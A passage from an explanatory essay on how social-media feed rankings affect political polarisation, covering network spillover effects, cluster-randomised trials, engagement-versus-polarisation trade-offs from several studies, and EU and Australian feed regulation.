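A simple formula separates the two effects. Let yᵢ be the gap between user i's ratings of the two parties:

yᵢ = α + βwᵢ + γtᵢ

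wᵢ is 1 if the user has the new feed and 0 otherwise, and tᵢ is the share of the user's contacts who have it. The direct effect is β, the effect through contacts is γ, and α is the gap when nobody has the new feed. In a trial with a few thousand scattered users, tᵢ is close to 0 for everyone, so the difference between the groups is β. If the platform launched the feed for everybody, the effect would be β + γ. If β is −1.5 degrees and γ is −1, the trial would show a fall of 1.5 degrees, but the launch would produce a fall of 2.5.

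Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't measure these further effects, and they expect them to be helpful, citing research showing that less polarised people share less polarising content. That is plausible, but γ could also have the opposite sign. If a ranker showed moderates' posts less often because the posts scored poorly for personal stories, the moderates' friends might see fewer moderate views. The forum with ten bridging members shows that the formula itself can also fail, since the last tie between two camps may matter far more than the first.

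### Creators who learn what the ranking rewards

People who post for a large audience watch which posts succeed. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, an essay in the *HKS Misinformation Review*, Clementson (2026) argues that research on persuasion misses this. Ranking by engagement rewards some messages, and creators learn which ones spread, so the ranking gradually changes what everyone can read. On this account, experiments can find little short-term effect on readers even while the ranking seriously harms the supply of information.

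Existing trials can't test this argument. Brady's participants kept posting as before, but this shows only how they responded to what they read. Their followers' feeds had mostly not changed, so the rewards for posting hadn't changed either. The same is true of the 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote during the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. A newspaper would also have no reason to rewrite its headlines if only five of its readers were in a trial.

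After a full launch, creators would have a reason to write for the new ranking, and Stray hopes that journalists and politicians would become more constructive. Creators might also learn to write whatever the classifier scores well. In the Downrank Toxic formula, a personal story has a weight of 1/6 and moral outrage a weight of −1/18. Raising a post's score for personal stories from 0 to 0.9 adds 0.15 points, while raising its score for outrage by the same amount subtracts only 0.05. If the other scores stayed the same, a furious post that opened with an anecdote would therefore rank above a calm post without one. A trial with a few thousand readers would not reveal this problem, because creators would not yet be writing for the new ranking.

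### Randomising whole clusters

To include the effect through contacts, a platform could divide its network into clusters of closely connected users and give everyone in a cluster the same feed. Suppose 80% of each user's ties stay within the cluster, and the platform treats half of the clusters at random. On average, half of a user's outside contacts then have the new feed. In treated clusters tᵢ is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and in the others it is 0.1. The difference between the groups is

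β + 0.8γ

With the values above, this gives a fall of 2.3 degrees, which is much closer to the true 2.5 than the 1.5 from a trial of scattered users. The remaining error comes from ties between clusters.

The platform could also treat different shares of users in different clusters. If all ties stayed within clusters, and the platform treated 10% of users in some clusters and 90% in others, it could compare users who kept their old feeds across the two kinds of cluster. Since neither group's feeds were changed, any difference between the groups would be 0.8γ, which would show whether the effect through contacts is helpful or harmful.

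The first difficulty is size. People in the same cluster resemble each other and react to the same local events, so each additional person provides less new information. The number of participants needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people surveyed in each cluster and ρ measures how alike their answers are, from 0 to 1. With individual assignment and a single survey at the end, a trial would need about 43,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.027 standard deviations. If it surveyed 1,000 people per cluster and ρ were only 0.01, it would need 11 times as many, or about 470,000.

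A platform could reduce this number by changing the feeds of everyone in a cluster but surveying only 50 of them. The factor would then be about 1.5, so 64,000 answers from roughly 1,300 clusters would be enough. But if each cluster had 1,000 members, the trial would still involve 1.3 million people, half of them with changed feeds. Researchers with a browser extension can't change the feeds of whole clusters. Stray's team spent more than $400,000 to recruit its 9,386 participants and could not ensure that their friends joined too.

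Drawing the clusters is harder still when the subject is polarisation. Software that keeps as many ties as possible inside clusters will tend to group political allies together. In the forum with two camps, it would make each camp a cluster, linked only by the ten members who follow somebody on the other side. The trial would then capture how the effects of a new feed spread among allies but largely miss how it changes contact between opponents. Mixed clusters would include more of that contact, but they would leave more ties running between clusters overall and bring the estimate closer to β. A people recommender makes the problem worse by creating new ties between clusters during the trial.

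Even an experiment with well-separated clusters would not measure how creators respond to a new ranking if their audiences are spread across all the clusters. If a tenth of a commentator's followers were in treated clusters, the other nine-tenths would still see posts under the old ranking, so the commentator would have less reason to post differently. To measure how creators respond, a platform would need to change the feed for nearly all of an audience at once, for example everyone who uses a particular language. There are few such groups, and they differ in many other ways, so comparing them would give an imprecise estimate.

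Smaller open networks may be the most practical place to start. The team behind the Prosocial Ranking Challenge is building GreenEarth, an open-source system that would let people on Bluesky and related apps choose feeds of this kind. People who choose such a feed are likely to differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups would not measure its effect. The team could pick communities at random, invite all their members to try the feed, and survey everyone invited, whether or not they accept, along with members of communities that weren't invited. People who declined would dilute the measured effect, but comparing whole communities would capture some of the effect that spreads between friends.

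## What lower polarisation costs in relevance and engagement

Changing a platform's ranking to limit polarisation can reduce predicted relevance, engagement or stated value, which are easy to confuse. Predicted relevance is the recommender's estimate, before a user sees a post, of how well it suits them. Engagement is what the user then does, such as clicking, replying or lingering. Stated value is what the user says about the post when asked. Capping the number of right-leaning articles in a list of ten reduced predicted relevance by 3%, but that figure came from the recommender's scores, not from readers' responses. Engagement and stated value can differ, for example if someone spends ten minutes arguing under a post and later says they wish they had never seen it.

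### What people react to and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement with what users said they valued on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 US users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm chose, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

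Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one. But users in this study rated tweets from the ranked timeline only 0.06 standard deviations higher than chronological tweets overall, and rated political tweets from it 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Tweets from the ranked timeline made users feel worse about the other political side, by 0.17 standard deviations.

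Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the same tweets, about 20 per user. A tweet scored 1 if the user said they wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the timeline. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement timeline. But almost all the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing the other side's tweets and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and the two timelines did not differ detectably in how they made users feel about either side. So a platform that ranked tweets by what users say they want would still need to measure polarisation separately.

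Many tweets had the same stated-value score, and the researchers had chosen among them at random. When they instead favoured tweets without hostility towards the other side, hostile content fell sharply and users did not see more from their own side. This did not reduce stated value, because the swapped tweets had equal scores.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the engagement algorithm had already picked half of the tweets. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome. X has since replaced the 2023 ranking system.

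### Two ways to write the trade-off

Let R(x) be the value of a set of recommendations x, measured as relevance, engagement or stated value, and let P(x) be the polarisation it is predicted to cause. A platform can combine them in a weighted sum:

maximise R(x) − λ · P(x)

where λ is how much value the platform would give up to lower polarisation by one unit. Alternatively, it can set a limit c:

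maximise R(x) subject to P(x) ≤ c

Finding the best R for every possible limit gives a curve called the Pareto frontier. A platform on the curve can't lower polarisation without losing some value, but one below it can improve either without worsening the other, as Milli and colleagues did when they changed how they broke ties. A platform that has never measured polarisation may well be below the curve, since Wang and Kleinberg found, using their conflict-awareness scores, that relevant suggestions can also reduce conflict.

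Suppose a feed has an engagement of 100 and a polarisation of 50. The platform can make five changes, each of which lowers polarisation by 10. They reduce engagement by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 15 points, and the platform makes them in that order, starting with the one that reduces engagement least.

| Limit on polarisation | Best engagement | Cost of the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | – |
| 40 | 99 | 1 |
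| 30 | 97 | 2 |
| 20 | 93 | 4 |
| 10 | 85 | 8 |
| 0 | 70 | 15 |

Demoting insults that few people enjoy might reduce engagement the least, and removing the political posts that users like best might reduce it the most. Lowering polarisation from 50 to 30 reduces engagement by 3 points, while lowering it from 20 to 0 reduces engagement by 23.

A weight of λ = 0.5 gives the same result as a polarisation limit of 20, because the platform makes every change that lowers engagement by less than 5 points. If an election doubles the engagement lost to each change, a platform using the weight drops the third change, so polarisation is 30. The limit keeps polarisation at 20, but the loss of engagement grows from 7 points to 14. A weight therefore protects engagement when controlling polarisation would reduce engagement most, which may be when control matters most.

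The rules can also differ when a platform has only a few designs to choose from. Suppose design A has an engagement of 100 and a polarisation of 50, B has 92 and 35, and C has 90 and 20. With a limit of 35, the platform chooses B, although giving up two more points of engagement would lower polarisation by another 15. If it used a weighted sum instead, it would never choose B, because A or C scores higher whatever the weight. The platform could also give A to half of its users and C to the rest, but it would have to predict the polarisation of that mixture separately rather than average 50 and 20, because users influence each other.

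### The price of variety in a retweet network

Baumann, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Engagement-Diversity Tradeoffs in Social Media*, calculated such a curve for a network in which users pass posts on. Their model sorts posts into T types. In each round, users see what the accounts they follow have retweeted, plus up to one unit of posts that the platform inserts:

new xₜ = Aₜxₜ + bₜ

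Here xₜ lists how many posts of type t each user sees, and bₜ lists how many the platform inserts. The entry in Aₜ for a user and an account they follow is the chance that the account retweets a post of type t, divided by the number of accounts the user follows. Engagement is the total number of retweets once the numbers in xₜ stop changing.

Diversity, δ, is the smallest amount of any type that any user sees. This is a demanding measure, since one user who never sees one type brings it down to zero. The cost of diversity is the share of engagement lost by requiring it:

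cost = 1 − (highest engagement with diversity of at least δ) / (highest engagement)

Baumann and colleagues proved that, for any δ up to 1/T,

cost ≤ Tδ(1 − α/β)

where every user's average chance of retweeting, taken across the types, is at least α, and no chance is above β. The cost also never exceeds (T − 1)δ. With four types, δ = 0.1, α = 0.03 and β = 0.05, the platform loses at most 16% of its engagement. If users are equally likely to retweet every type, it loses nothing.

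The formula is easiest to derive for users who follow nobody. The platform shows each of them δ of every type, which produces at least Tδα retweets, and fills the remaining 1 − Tδ with the user's favourite type. If the user retweets the favourite type with probability β, showing only that type would produce β retweets. The loss is therefore at most Tδ(β − α), and dividing by β gives the bound.

The theorem's main result is that the same bound holds for every network, however retweets spread. Followed accounts supply some of the required variety. If they already bring a user 0.04 units of a type, the platform has to insert only 0.06 to reach 0.1 and can give the saved space to the user's favourite posts.

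The researchers then estimated retweet probabilities from two Twitter debates in 2016, one on abortion (7,284 users) and one on gun control (3,975 users). They defined the types by grouping hashtags that often appeared together, which gave four types for abortion and five for gun control. The table shows how much diversity a platform could get for a given loss of engagement.

| Engagement given up | Diversity, abortion | Diversity, gun control |
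|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 0.03 | about 0.025 |
| 10% | about 0.07 | about 0.04 |

These losses are about half to two-thirds of the worst case, (T − 1)δ. They are still considerable, because showing every type equally would guarantee a diversity of 0.25 for abortion and 0.2 for gun control. In the gun-control debate, giving up a second 5% of engagement increased diversity less than giving up the first 5%. The trade-off generally improved when the researchers assumed that people retweeted more readily.

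The study doesn't establish how much relevance or engagement a platform would lose by lowering polarisation. The hashtag groups may reflect different subjects as well as opposing sides, and the model doesn't include opinions that could change. The study also makes its comparison with a platform that plans for all later retweets. Baumann and colleagues note that Twitter's published algorithm accounted only for the immediate reaction, so a real platform would start with less engagement and might lose less.

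*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz et al.) reports a related trade-off from a field experiment on Spotify, in which some users got personalised podcast recommendations and others got recommendations based on demographics. Personalisation raised podcast streams by 28.9% and reduced the diversity of what each person streamed by 11.5%. Going back to demographic recommendations would therefore reduce streams by about 22%. Few platforms would voluntarily accept that loss, but it comes from removing personalisation altogether. The steps on the curve that lose the least relevance change recommendations much less.

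### Rankings that learn from engagement

Tastes in Baumann and colleagues' model stay fixed, and the ranking doesn't respond to what people click. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) examines a ranking that changes after every click. Each list had ten news articles about the same event, two from each of five political positions from extreme left to extreme right. An article gained one point of popularity for a click and 1 + η points if the reader also said they would like or share it. With full personalisation, left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers had separate rankings, each based only on that group's behaviour.

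In a first experiment on how people use such lists, 432 US participants each saw four lists in random order in May and June 2025, on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Moving an article up one place made a click about 9% more likely, so participants were about 2.2 times as likely to click the top article as an equally appealing one at the bottom. They favoured articles that matched their views. After clicking, about half of the participants at either extreme said they would like or share the article, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists.

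In the second experiment, 1,534 participants used rankings shaped by earlier participants' choices. Half of the rankings counted only clicks and were the same for everyone. The others were fully personalised and used η = 100, so an article that someone clicked and wanted to share gained 101 points. Each system had three separate rankings per topic, and each ranking received about 253 visits.

Under the personalised system, left- and right-leaning participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often, and on centrist articles about 15–20% less often. Extreme-right articles had an average position of 7.7 in the shared ranking and 3.2 in the ranking for right-leaning readers. The gap between what the two sides read widened significantly for every topic except gender policies.

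This probably happens because people with extreme views award the most points, which moves extreme articles up to where more moderate allies see and click them. However, each person in a ranking affects those who come later, so their clicks aren't independent evidence. D'Ignazi and colleagues found the same pattern when they grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, but with three rankings per topic, they had too few to test significance by treating each whole ranking as one observation.

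The experiment also can't show how much engagement a platform would lose with the neutral ranking, because participants had to click exactly one article and couldn't read more or leave. It changed personalisation and the reward for engagement together. Only the simulations separated them, and there personalisation had the larger effect on the gap between the sides. If news readers respond as Spotify's podcast listeners did, reducing personalisation would also greatly reduce engagement. A platform might lose less engagement by starting with a lower reward for likes and shares.

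### Why a short test can mislead

A short test shows how engagement changes while people stay on a platform, but platforms also care about how long they stay. Suppose 1% of users leave each month, so the average user stays for 100 months. A new ranking reduces daily use by 5%. If it also reduces monthly departures to 0.8%, the average stay rises to 125 months, and the total time each user spends rises by 19%. If departures instead rise to 1.2%, total time falls by 21%.

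A one-month trial would show a loss of about 5% in both cases. It would need about 35,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in departures from 1% to 0.8% in that month.

Early results can overstate the loss of relevance and engagement because users and software need time to adapt. People may ignore unfamiliar accounts until they learn which ones they like. The model that predicts engagement also has little data on how people react to posts the old ranking seldom showed, so its first choices among them may be poor.

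Tests can understate the loss of relevance and engagement if people take months to notice that posts they enjoyed are gone, or to find them on another app. People can also shift their time between platforms, as they may have done in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge when the ranking penalised hostile posts.

Estimates of the benefit have the same problem. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after each tweet, and those feelings may fade. On the other hand, their chronological timeline showed tweets from accounts that users had found partly through the algorithm, and the people posting may have learned what it promoted. The comparison could therefore understate how much the algorithm had changed Twitter over the years.

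### Who has reason to accept the cost

A company loses revenue if engagement falls, while most of the benefit of lower polarisation goes to society. A company that acts alone may also lose users to a rival that keeps the old ranking. Hutchinson (2026) notes in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said engagement falls when people use a chronological feed, even though users claim to prefer one. Companies still have reason to make changes that cost almost nothing, and more expensive ones if they expect users to stay longer as a result.

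A user who chooses a less polarising feed misses some posts they would have enjoyed, but much of the benefit depends on what other users see and share.

Governments can require all companies to accept the loss of relevance and engagement. An Australian government summary, the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), reports a review's finding that a legal duty of care would counteract commercial incentives to maximise engagement, including by promoting extreme content.

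### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and the assessment must consider how the design of recommender systems influences them. Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, which can include testing and adapting their recommender systems.

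Neither article mentions polarisation or requires a numerical forecast, so a platform can describe a risk in words and rate it as low, medium or high. The large platforms published their first assessments in late 2024. No published assessment seems to forecast how a change in ranking would alter polarisation across a network, although the assessment that platforms must make before launching important features would be a natural place to do so.

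A forecast would also help regulators decide what is proportionate. In the example with five changes, the same 10-point fall in polarisation comes with a 1-point loss of engagement at one end of the curve and a 15-point loss at the other. A regulator who doesn't know where a platform is on its curve can't tell which loss a measure would cause. The platform has the data needed to draw the curve and a financial reason to exaggerate the loss, so independent auditors would have to check the curve.

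The Act also requires very large platforms to offer users at least one version of their recommender that isn't based on profiling, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains. This limits the data used for ranking, but a feed of the most popular posts in the country would comply and could still be full of hostility.

### Australia's choice of default feed

Australia has adopted a different remedy, which lets people choose their feed and sets no target for polarisation. According to *My feed, My Way*, a September 2026 media release from the Prime Minister of Australia, platforms will have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. One option includes personalised recommendations, and the other shows the friends and creators a user follows. Some reports described the plan as a move to chronological feeds by default, but the release doesn't.

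Parliament passed the law on 25 November 2026. GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) reports that the law gives the communications minister power to set the detailed rules, and that the wider duty of care takes effect after 12 months. The maximum penalty for breaching that duty is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

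The wider duty may not cover polarisation either. UTS (2026) found little sign that the September draft's idea of a safe online environment would extend to risks to democracy or elections, which are central to the EU's law.

The government estimates that the reforms will cost Australian businesses an average of A$1.4 million a year over ten years. The Office of Impact Analysis lists the costs of legal work, compliance systems and reporting, but not of lost engagement, which could cost a big platform much more if many people choose the feed of followed accounts.

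Evidence from Twitter suggests that such a feed would contain less anger and hostility if it were chronological. However, GeekRadar points out that the choice determines which accounts supply the posts but not their order. A platform could still put the posts most likely to provoke replies at the top, as Epstein and colleagues suspect X's ranking did.

Gauthier and colleagues found a lasting influence on whom people follow, which a chronological order wouldn't undo. A chronological feed also wouldn't introduce people who disagree to each other, so members of a divided forum who followed only their own camp would still see only that camp.
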